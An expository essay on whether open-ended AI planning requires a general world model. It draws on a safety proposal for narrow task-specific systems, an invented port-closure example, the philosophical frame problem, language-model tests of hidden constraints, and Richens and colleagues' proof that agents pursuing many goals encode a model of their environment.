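# Whether Open-Ended Planning Requires a General World Model

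## What the question asks, and the terms it depends on

Open-ended planning means choosing steps toward a goal when nobody has listed in advance the facts, actions and obstacles that will matter. A world model is information a system can use to predict what follows from an action in a given state. A general world model covers many very different domains and their effects on one another. AI safety researchers disagree about whether open-ended planning requires one.

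The disagreement matters because some safety proposals would let each AI system exceed human ability at only one task. One system might design proteins, another route freight, and another check contracts, but none would have the range to form and pursue a plan of its own. Such a collection is useful for strategy only if something combines the separate abilities. If combining them takes broad knowledge of the world, the proposals still require a general system. If narrow systems can do it, a government or a company could have superhuman strategic help without building a general system.

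### Why strong tools do not add up to a plan

A narrow capability, however strong, does little by itself to change a strategic situation. Suppose a program designs better ship engines than any engineer. The balance between two navies doesn't change until a government pays for the engines, shipyards install them and crews learn to run them, all before the other navy responds. None of those steps is engine design, and someone has to coordinate them.

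Economists have modelled the same gap formally. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes firms whose workers, human or AI, have skill at particular tasks (competence) and a separate ability to work with others (coordination). In its worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The model takes the harmonic mean of the firm's average skills, so one weak skill lowers the whole firm's score. Coders alone score 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while an even mix of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and so scores 5. Switching from coders alone to the even mix raises output per worker in a six-person firm from 5.0 to 13.8, without any change in individual skills. Adding two coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks and would rank last on any individual test, raises average coordination. The best firm size then goes from six to seven, and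 total output from 165.3 to 182.0.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't prove anything about actual firms, and Imas and colleagues call their output formula a little ad hoc. They also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87% of benchmark tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost context at handoffs and didn't check work properly. Those systems are more than a year old, so the failure rates have probably changed. Neither the model nor the measurements show how much a coordinator has to know. The model represents coordination as a single number, and a worker could score high through wide knowledge or by being easy to work with.

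### An invented example: the closed port

The following case is invented. A country's main port closes overnight. The government has four AI tools, each better at its job than any human specialist:

- A freight router receives cargoes, destinations and road capacities, and returns truck schedules.
- A price forecaster receives expected supplies and returns prices.
- A power-grid scheduler receives demand and the list of working plants, and returns a plan for each hour, with diesel reserved for backup generators.
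- A legal checker receives a proposed measure and returns a verdict on whether the law allows it.

With the port shut, the router brings goods in by truck from border crossings and smaller harbours. The trucks burn diesel, and the only diesel available is what the grid scheduler has reserved for the generators. Normally a tanker would deliver more, but the diesel came through the port. No interface has a field for diesel stock, so no tool returns a warning. The truck schedule is the best one for the cargoes and roads that the router received, the grid plan works if the generators have fuel, and the legal checker approves both. But there isn't enough diesel to carry out both plans, so either the trucks or the generators will run out.

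An official who knew that trucks and generators burn the same fuel, and that the fuel arrives by sea, would quickly spot the conflict, and a programmer could fix it in an afternoon by adding a field. The dispute is over whether anyone could have known to add that field before the port closed, and what kind of system is needed to notice that it is missing.

### Tools, interfaces and the integrator

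Each of the four is a *narrow tool*, a system that performs one specified kind of task, however well. Each has a *fixed interface*, a predetermined list of what the tool may receive and return. The *integrator* is the part of the system, human or machine, that combines the outputs of several tools into one plan. In the port case, it might be a minister's emergency staff, a scheduling program, or a large language model with access to all four tools.

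*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an integrator, an orchestrating agent that has to produce a financial report. It sends one agent to search for market news and company filings, a second to extract revenue and net income from the filings, and a third to run code on the numbers, then writes up the results. The group can do something that no member can do alone. This does not show that the orchestrator is good at open-ended planning, because anyone who has written such a report knows the steps beforehand. In the port case, by contrast, there is no list of steps, and the item that decides the outcome does not appear on anyone's form.

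An integrator can be a group rather than a single program. Tomašev and colleagues allow for groups with no central orchestrator, in which agents buy skills from one another and prices largely determine how those skills are combined. People can also have different roles. A person may do narrow work for the system, such as a physical task or an expert judgement, while machines set the objectives, or the person may be the integrator and use the machines as tools. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements, but the person supplies the broad knowledge that the dispute is about only in the second.

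Tomašev and colleagues also point to shared standards for communication between AI agents and tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, as the infrastructure that connects such groups. A shared protocol standardises how messages travel but may still allow almost any content, whereas a fixed interface also limits the content. For example, an integrator using a shared protocol might be able to ask a tool a free-form question about fuel, while one using a fixed interface could only fill in the router's form.

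### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that covers over 400 works, sorts the meanings by research community. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward, a world model is a learned representation of how an environment changes, which lets an agent simulate actions before taking them. In computer vision, it is often a generator of video or 3D scenes. Among builders of language-based agents, it can be a simulation in text.

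The survey *World Models* (2026) likewise finds no universally accepted definition. It shows that, as a result, a video generator may be called a world model although it cannot predict what an action would change, while a small model that supports good planning may seem insufficiently general. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines the term much more strictly, as a compressed model of how the *physical* world changes that can handle data from every perceptual modality. A ledger of the country's diesel, with rules for who burns how much, would not be a world model by that definition.

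For a question about planning, though, the relevant case is the ledger rather than the video generator, because a planner needs predictions of the form "if we do this, that follows". That is why the definition at the start is in terms of actions and states. This definition is close to the usage in reinforcement learning, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version of it. The information can take any form, including hand-written rules, a separate simulator, or the weights of a network that only outputs actions.

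A world model also does not have to capture everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that any model keeps selected properties that suit its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere keeps what affects the weather. Different world models may also represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction. So "requires a general world model" cannot sensibly mean "requires a complete copy of the world", and showing that no such copy is possible does not answer the question. A world model is general if it covers many domains and includes the effects that cross from one to another. Separate models of freight, prices, electricity and law, however good, are not a general world model if none of them includes the fact that trucks and generators use the same fuel.

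Chu and colleagues also grade world models by what they can support. A "Predictor" forecasts a single step. A "Simulator" chains forecasts over many steps, gives different futures for different actions, and follows the physical, digital, social or scientific laws of its domain. An "Evolver" revises its own structure when its predictions keep failing. A Simulator that included diesel would have exposed the conflict before any truck moved. One that left diesel out would have produced a coherent but wrong forecast, and more computing time would not have corrected it. Only an Evolver could then add the missing variable, and the evidence that prompts the revision may be a failure the country has already suffered.

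### Three readings of "requires"

On the *logical reading*, no system could do open-ended planning without a general world model, whatever its design or resources. Richens and colleagues defend a claim of this type. They argue that any agent that does well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That model is *general* only if the environment spans many domains. The conclusion also doesn't apply to agents that aim only at the immediate next step.

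On the *cost reading*, narrow tools could manage in principle, but only with an impractical amount of work. One way to prevent the diesel failure is to check every combination of tools for shared resources beforehand. Four tools make six pairs. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and checking only pairs can miss a shortage that appears only when three tools draw on the same stock. If most combinations involve unrelated tools, far less checking is needed, so this reading depends more on facts about the world than on logic. General systems are expensive too. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, which pushes businesses toward cheaper specialised agents.

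On the *competitive reading*, narrow tools plan adequately and affordably, but their owners still lose to rivals who use general systems. If a neighbouring state wants the same spare trucks and fuel, and its general planner orders them by dawn, a sound plan finished at noon is worth little. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) models general capability as the product of many task-focused services, and he thinks this competitive pressure is weaker in strategy than it first appears. He argues that speed is decisive in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but that strategic plans run over long periods and can include prompt responses that people approved earlier, so decision makers can choose among options that AI systems suggest without falling behind. This argument concerns who chooses among the options and leaves open whether the systems that suggest them can be narrow.

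The readings have quite different policy implications. Refuting the logical reading would show that a narrow design is possible, but not that anyone could afford it or would keep using it under pressure. If only the competitive reading holds, rivals could in principle remove the requirement by agreeing to restrain themselves, which they couldn't do if it were a logical necessity.

### Knowledge, planner and goals

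The word "general" can describe a system's knowledge, its planning, or its goals. General knowledge covers many domains and how they affect one another. A general planner is a procedure that looks for a course of action in whatever problem it is given. General goals concern the state of the world beyond any one task. A system can have one of these without the others.

Early AI planning provides an example of a general planner with very little knowledge. *Business World Model* (2026) describes how Fikes and Nilsson, in 1971, represented each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, and treated planning as a search through the resulting changes of state. The search could run on any domain described in this form, but a person had to write the description by hand. Chu and colleagues give an example with no planner, a weather emulator that can simulate many steps well but does not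 choose actions.

Drexler uses machine translation as an example of a narrow task that requires wide knowledge. Good translation draws on knowledge of sports, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives, yet the task is only to turn one string of text into another. Drexler, a leading advocate of task-focused services, grants that some tasks may need broad, integrated knowledge of the human world. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a more ambitious design that also applies wide knowledge to a narrow task, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI". It would form theories about the world and estimate the probable effects of actions that other AI systems recommend, but it would not act itself.

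*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) separates knowledge from planning differently. It keeps a language model as the store of learned patterns and assigns the work of applying constraints, checking results and preserving state to a separate layer above. Such separations may not hold inside a trained system. Zhu shows that predicting the next action and predicting an action's consequences can both come from one joint distribution over actions and observations, so a single network may do both jobs without having separable parts for knowledge and planning, even though the two are distinct concepts.

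### The main positions

One side holds that the integrator needs a general world model because anything may matter in a new situation, and nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. Its advocates also argue that skill carries over between domains, so a system that combines tools well in one field will tend to be capable in many.

The other side holds that the work of combining can also be divided into narrow, well-specified problems with fixed interfaces between them. On this view, broad capability comes from organising many limited systems, and no single system needs to understand the whole.

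People who hold intermediate positions accept that some part of the system must have broad knowledge, but deny that this part must also plan or have goals of its own. Some would put the knowledge in a system that only answers questions, and others would leave the final choice among plans to people.

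## The frame problem and the claim that anything may turn out to matter

The claim that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance is older than the dispute over narrow AI. It comes from work on the frame problem. Logicians use that name for the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged, and they have workable solutions to it. Philosophers use it for the problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without examining everything. The argument that an integrator needs broad knowledge is based on this second problem.

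### The problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the logical problem in 1969, when many researchers hoped to make robots reason by deduction. *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with two actions, painting and moving. Two rules give their effects:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but classical logic yields only that A is in the garden. By the painting rule A is blue after the first step, and neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. To get the full conclusion, the programmer has to add two *frame axioms*, which state non-effects:

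- After Move(x, p), x has the colour it had before.
- After Paint(x, c), x is at the position it had before.

Now the deduction works. After the painting, A is blue and still in the house. After the move, it is in the garden and still blue.

A realistic model needs a great many of these axioms. A model with M actions and N properties has M × N action-property pairs, and each pair needs a rule for either an effect or a non-effect. Most actions change very few properties, so almost all of the rules are frame axioms. If a model of the port crisis had 50 actions and 200 properties, and each action changed two properties, the programmer would write 100 effect rules and 9,900 frame axioms. Adding one more property, such as the diesel stock, would take another 50 rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) that a blanket rule like "anything blue stays blue" would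 not solve the problem, because some actions do change colours.

The programmer wants a default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changed it. A conclusion drawn from this rule has to be withdrawn when an exception turns up, for example when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding premises to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a naive version of the default gives wrong answers even in a very simple scenario (the "Yale shooting problem"). A full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. Several solutions now exist that are good enough for logic-based AI, and the Stanford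 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

These solutions save the programmer from writing out non-effects, but someone still has to supply the effects. If the description of "dispatch trucks" leaves out the diesel they burn, a program using the default will treat the diesel stock as unchanged. Dennett made the same objection to Fikes and Nilsson's early planner, which assumed that an action changes only what its definition lists. If someone carries a plate of turkey to the table and the definition mentions only the plate, the planner's model still has the turkey in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition of "carry", but each patch tends to create other problems.

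### The problem in philosophy

Dennett introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing the irrelevant ones when its bomb goes off.

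The tools in the port example fail in the same way as R1. A programmer who tried to fix them by making the integrator deduce every consequence of every truck journey would have built R1D1. A relevance filter does not help if it has to examine each consequence before discarding it. Dennett thinks a planner has to ignore most of what it knows without first going through it.

He also argues that better knowledge wouldn't be enough. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.997 probability that the bomb would stay on the wagon as it moved, it would still have to find that number among all the others before the bomb went off.

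The philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of the mind around this difficulty in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). On his account, perception is the work of modules, which are much like narrow tools with fixed interfaces because each can use only its own store of information. Deciding what to believe, by contrast, is like testing hypotheses in science. *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* (Dietrich and Fields, 1995) sets out the two properties Fodor gives this process. It is *isotropic*, meaning that evidence for a hypothesis may come from any field, so that "our botany constrains our astronomy". It is also *Quineian*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for any one belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. A process with these properties is called unencapsulated because it may draw on anything the system knows. Fodor held that nobody understands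 how a computer could work this way, and he expected this to remain true for a very long time.

The two properties create separate problems, and only one of them bears much on integrators. Fodor's later argument from the Quineian property uses examples such as the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A belief's importance therefore depends on its context, and Fodor concluded that a computer can't capture that importance because it works on the fixed internal form of each belief. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reject this argument, pointing out that a fixed contribution can have different results in different contexts. Adding a gram of mass to the moon changes almost nothing, while adding the same gram to a star on the brink of collapse could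 change a great deal. Likewise, a truck schedule might burn 40,000 litres of diesel whatever the power grid is doing. A program that only adds up litres can find out whether this causes a crisis, because that depends on how much diesel is in reserve.

The remaining problem is relevance, which comes from isotropy. If any belief may bear on any other, a reasoner needs a way to find the right ones in time. Ludwig and Schneider treat this as an unsolved empirical puzzle and see no proof that computers cannot solve it.

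Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, argued that rules for relevance would not help, because relevance depends on context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. So the robot first has to recognise the context. But it does this by picking out the relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the robot has to recognise in the same way. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". In the port example, a rule such as "in a fuel emergency, check every user of diesel" would have saved the plan. But the port's closure looked like a freight emergency, and a system could only have classified it as a fuel emergency if it already connected the port with diesel.

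Philosophers in this tradition add that classical AI's successes came in chess and small artificial worlds, where the programmer knows beforehand every fact that could be relevant. Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Rodney Brooks's robots, which in his view responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

### From relevance to a broadly informed integrator

These philosophers were writing about minds and robots rather than about teams of AI tools. Applied to the integrator, their argument goes as follows:

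1. In a new situation, any fact may turn out to bear on the plan.
2. So nobody can list the relevant facts in advance.
3. So an integrator that receives only what a predetermined list lets through will sometimes miss a fact that decides the outcome.
4. So the integrator must be able to draw on anything that the system as a whole knows.
5. To choose what to draw on, it must recognise relevance across domains.
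6. So the integrator itself needs broad knowledge of the world.

Step 1 is about what planners can rule out beforehand. It does not imply that many facts matter at once. In the port example, a single missing quantity ruins the plan. How often distant facts matter depends on coupling, which is how much the best solution to one part of a problem depends on the choices made in another.

Step 2 is too strong. Nobody could list every relevant fact, but someone could have listed *kinds* of fact. An instruction to record every stock that two or more tools use up would have revealed the diesel problem, even if nobody had foreseen the closure. But suppose there is plenty of fuel, and half the truck drivers are army reservists whom the army calls up the same night. A register of physical stocks doesn't include this. The designers could add a register of staff, and then one of other claims on the staff.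 A list of kinds covers much more than a list of facts, but however many kinds they add, some situations will fall outside it.

If so, step 3 follows only if it is qualified with "sometimes". A minister's staff would also overlook things, so someone would have to compare the two in practice to know whether a fixed list does worse.

Step 4 is well supported. In the original example, the grid scheduler had already set aside the diesel, but its interface gave the integrator no way to find this out. If an integrator can't reach information that other parts of the system hold, some failures are unavoidable.

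The two sides disagree about step 5. An official asks about fuel because she knows that trucks burn it. A routine can also find the conflict without this knowledge, by querying every tool for what its plan uses up and checking for items that appear twice. The routine fails in the case of the reservists because the army isn't one of the tools, so somebody has to think of asking it. Some recognition of relevance therefore has to go beyond routine, and how much depends on how many crises are like this one.

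Step 6 places the knowledge in the integrator itself, but the port example doesn't support this. An official who knew nothing about fuel could have called an experienced colleague, read out the plan and asked what was missing.

### Replies to Fodor and Dreyfus

One reply is that people don't solve the relevance problem either. McDermott noted that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information, as beginners at chess do. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality treats a decision as rational if it makes good use of limited time and computing power. By that standard, a system may stop thinking early and accept some errors. Fodor answered that this standard permits a limit on the search but leaves open the original question of where to set it.

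His answer is fair as philosophy, but it is less troubling for an engineer, who can move the boundary by trial and error as long as new problems resemble old ones. Most symbolic AI programs did something like this. They used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the facts that an action obviously changes. A robot that uses it to take a cup from a cupboard may lose track of a spoon that was in the cup. In a familiar kitchen, the designers will soon learn to account for such cases. In a new strategic situation, though, they have no earlier trials to learn from, so Fodor's question becomes practical again.

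Another reply is that a process with access to everything need not be slow. A search engine finds every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among several billion, in a fraction of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this doesn't solve the relevance problem, because the index is useful once someone has typed the words, and the hard part is realising that bananas and mandolins bear on the task. Similarly, a planner who searches for "diesel", "trucks" and "generators" will get an answer at once, but anyone who thinks of those three words together has already found the conflict. Still, the example shows that a planner can have very broad knowledge available without storing it all or reading through it.

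Some critics doubt that Fodor's problem is well posed. Hayes complained that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". *How to Stop Thinking* (Stephens, 2008) reports that Hayes held the frame problem to be about which axioms to give a machine, so it would remain even on an infinitely fast computer. He was mostly objecting to Fodor's use of the name. Stephens replies that the whole purpose of the axioms is to limit the processing that follows, so Hayes's problem is closer to Fodor's than Hayes allowed.

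Sperber and Wilson (1996) raise a more substantial objection in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Fodor assumes that rational thought uses all the relevant evidence available, and they reply that nobody thinks like this. Someone planning a dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and decides on osso bucco, without going through years of other evidence about her tastes, including a remark that good veal is hard to find. On their account, the mind balances the effect of a piece of information on its beliefs against the effort of processing it. It starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember and moves on when this stops yielding results. The easiest items tend to be relevant because evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory that way.

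This is a plausible account of ordinary thinking, but it offers less for open-ended planning. The ideas that come easily to mind in a crisis reflect earlier crises. Sperber and Wilson accept that their method would abandon some promising lines of thought too early, and that an isolated individual would have no chance of making a scientific discovery. They suggest that science works because many people communicate over a long time. If they are right, no single mind does science, which is the best example of reasoning in which anything may be relevant.

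Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that nothing could be fully unencapsulated. Relevance often becomes clear only afterwards. When biologists rediscovered Mendel's genetics in the early twentieth century, they thought it rivaled Darwin's theory, and only later saw that it supported Darwin. A reasoner that never overlooked relevant evidence would have to consider all the evidence in the universe. Dietrich and Fields instead propose a "promiscuous" search, in which the system compares the problem with the obvious candidates and with beliefs from any field that resemble it slightly. They only sketch this search and don't test it. But if even the human mind has to rely on a broad and imperfect search, step 4 should not require more of an integrator.

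### Minds made of specialists

If the human mind were a collection of narrow systems, it would be a working example of the kind of planner that advocates of narrow AI want to build. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a view like this, called *massive modularity*. As Stephens summarises it, the mind has no general-purpose reasoner at its centre, and common-sense reasoning across domains is a "virtual" faculty that comes from many modules working together.

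Stephens defends this model but argues that it may be circular. Carruthers uses context to explain which memories and goals become active, but if recognising the context already requires a judgement of relevance, Dreyfus's regress begins again. Because Carruthers gives natural language a central part in determining relevance, Stephens tries to repair the model with research on how listeners work out what speakers mean. But a sentence can be about almost anything, so even if Carruthers is right about people, his theory supports narrow modules that exchange open-ended messages rather than narrow AI tools with fixed interfaces.

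Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, also distributes the work. Specialist processes run in parallel and compete for a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning content to all of them. In 2005 Murray Shanahan and Baars offered this design as an answer to the frame problem. The blog Conscious Entities explains how it would save Dennett's robot. One specialist watches for the bomb coming along with the wagon, and when it detects this, it signals strongly enough to win, so the workspace doesn't search for relevant facts. In the port example, a fuel monitor might do the same job.

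The blog post questions whether this solves the problem. The robot now needs unlimited specialists instead of unlimited time. If there is one for every possible consequence, many will be signalling at any moment, and the useless signals will drown out the one about the bomb. If the designers install only relevant specialists, or the workspace admits only relevant signals, somebody or something has to decide what is relevant. The post also asks how such different specialists could understand each other's messages. The same question arises for the tools in the port, since a freight router with no input for fuel can't use a broadcast about diesel.

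Gurnee and colleagues wrote in July 2026 about a workspace-like structure in language models. Such a structure could make one piece of content available to many parts of a network, but that would not show that the right content gets there. Tests of behaviour are a more direct way to find out.

### Whether language models solve the problem

Nobody writes frame axioms for a language model, so the logical problem doesn't arise in its original form. The old complaint about chess and artificial worlds is also out of date, because a model trained on a large share of what people have written has information about diesel, army reservists and bombs. Researchers need to test whether a model uses the right fact when nobody has mentioned it.

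Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested the frame problem directly by giving 13 models a list of ten things happening in a city, such as an apartment building close to collapse and mimosa flowering in a park. The models had to say which ones affect the route to the library, then revise the route after a path closed and the user asked to go on to a museum. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, the three other commercial models scored between 41.0 and 47.0, and the small open models scored between 0 and 28.

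These scores are weak evidence. Each model had only five attempts, and the only grader, GPT-4o, was also one of the models under test. More importantly, the prompt lists the ten candidate facts. Sorting them is much easier than thinking of one that isn't listed, which is the hard part of the frame problem.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 comes closer. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, report that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models tested later answered correctly across repeated trials. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents the question as a modern example of the frame problem, because people immediately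 infer where the car is, though the question omits it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience, in that the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. The models seem to do roughly what Sperber and Wilson describe, beginning with what is easiest to notice, but they stop too early.

Better prompts help, but not reliably. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 85%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same technique gave 100% accuracy in a ten-line prompt but only 0 to 30% in a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in products. The second result is more worrying because an integrator would normally work with long inputs.

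Li and colleagues also show that a model may give the correct answer for the wrong reason. It might answer "drive" because it accounted for the car having to be there, or because driving is usually the safe answer. To tell these apart, they removed the hidden constraint. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine, and a model that still answers "drive" was not responding to the constraint. They built 100 such pairs of scenarios, had human raters validate each one, and ran ten models on them. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, minus the rate when it is absent. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the constraint scores 0. The table gives four of the ten models and the human raters.

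| | Cautious choice, constraint present | Cautious choice, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, though the comparison somewhat favours the raters because their agreement also decided which scenarios went into the test. The better models rarely missed a constraint that applied, but more often acted on one that didn't. An integrator that makes this error might leave trucks idle because of a fuel shortage that doesn't exist.

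In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking. They repeated this for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. If a model treated the car's presence at the car wash as a requirement, its preference for driving there would not depend on distance. In all seven models, the preference changed with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, as if it were one more consideration. Six of the seven still recommended walking at short range.

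These results are evidence against the idea that broad knowledge is enough. The models' training data covers the fact that a car wash needs a car, but they often failed to use it, much like Dennett's robot with its perfect table of probabilities. The failures don't show that narrow tools would do better, since a tool with no information about cars could not have answered at all. The tests are also far from open-ended planning, because each scenario has two options and one hidden constraint, while the port has no list of options. The scores may already be out of date, since newer models exist.

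### Access to knowledge or one general model

Fodor's argument gives a good reason not to cut a planner off from any source of information, but no reason to keep all the information in one place. Findings in botany may constrain astronomy even though different people study the two fields. In the same way, a planner could combine information from specialised databases, human experts, or a general model that only answers questions. The argument therefore supports requiring access to broad knowledge, which is a weaker requirement than a single general world model that does the planning.

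The difficulty is that the integrator has to know what to ask. It could instead announce its plan and let the recipients judge whether it affects them. If the integrator tells every ministry that it intends to use all the country's truck drivers from Monday, the defence ministry will point out that some of them are reservists, even if the integrator never thought of the army. This is close to Shanahan and Baars's design, in which recognising what is relevant is mostly left to the specialists.

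But the defence ministry has to understand a message on a subject nobody foresaw and send a reply nobody specified in advance, and a fixed interface allows neither. The argument from relevance therefore counts more against fixed interfaces than against narrow knowledge. A group of specialists may know enough between them, provided they can send each other messages about anything. The integrator would also have to decide which of a hundred replies deserve attention. That takes some breadth of judgement, though probably less than anticipating the replies would.

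## Proofs that agents with many goals encode a model of their environment

Fodor and Dreyfus argued informally that a planner must be able to draw on anything it knows. Since 2024, several researchers have instead started from how well an agent performs and proved what it must have learned, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the best-known proof, for their version of the logical reading. How widely it applies depends on its assumptions.

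### States, goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process* with a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state s and action a, there is a probability P that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on the error in each.

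The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

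The theorem allows for imperfect agents. An agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 has to succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this requirement for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

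### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof treats the agent's first action as a bet. Suppose a truck sent over a mountain road has a 0.7 chance of arriving the same day, and an examiner wants to find this number by questioning a planner. The examiner sets a goal with two alternatives, that the truck arrives the same day on at most k of ten trips or that it does so on more than k. The planner must commit to one with its first action, say a red flag for "at most k" or a green flag for "more than k". It can't influence how many trips finish the same day, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely alternative.

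The examiner asks about k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. At k = 6, there is a 65% chance that more than six trucks will arrive the same day, so the best planner raises the green flag. At k = 7, the chance of more than seven is only 38%, so the planner switches to red. It switches at the median number of arrivals, which is always within one of the average (here 10 × 0.7 = 7), so the examiner estimates the probability as 7/10.

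An imperfect planner gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may bet on the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. It could then switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the examiner's estimate would be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. It can't switch at k = 5, where the alternatives have chances of 15% and 85%. With more trips, the possible switching points span a smaller share of the total, so the estimate improves.

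A goal with ten trips has depth 21, because the flag is one subgoal and each trip adds two more, one for setting off from the starting point and one for the outcome. The examiner can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. To do this, the examiner needs only the planner's first action under each goal and doesn't have to look inside the planner.

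### How accurate the model must be

The theorem limits the error in each recovered probability P:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

At depth 2 the limit is useless, because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, it is informative. For a perfect agent, the formula gives a looser limit than necessary, since the median argument alone shows that the error is at most 1/50, or 0.02. More surprisingly, an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (the row with δ = 0.9) must still encode the probability to within 0.02 if it keeps up that rate on goals with 10,001 subgoals.

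Rare outcomes are an exception. For an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the permitted error at depth 101 is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the outcome as impossible. Reducing the permitted error to half the probability would take a depth of about 8,000. Strategic surprises are often rare outcomes, such as a neighbouring state closing its border in response to a plan, and a planner could leave them out and still meet the requirement on fairly deep goals.

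### Agents that look one step ahead

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove the exception for agents that aim only at the next step. Even a perfect agent of this type needs to know only which action gives the best chance of the outcome it wants, not what that chance is. For the proof, they consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about them.

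This doesn't exempt narrow tools in general, since some of them plan far ahead. A freight router that plans a week of trips pursues goals with many steps, so the main theorem applies to it and it needs a model of the road network.

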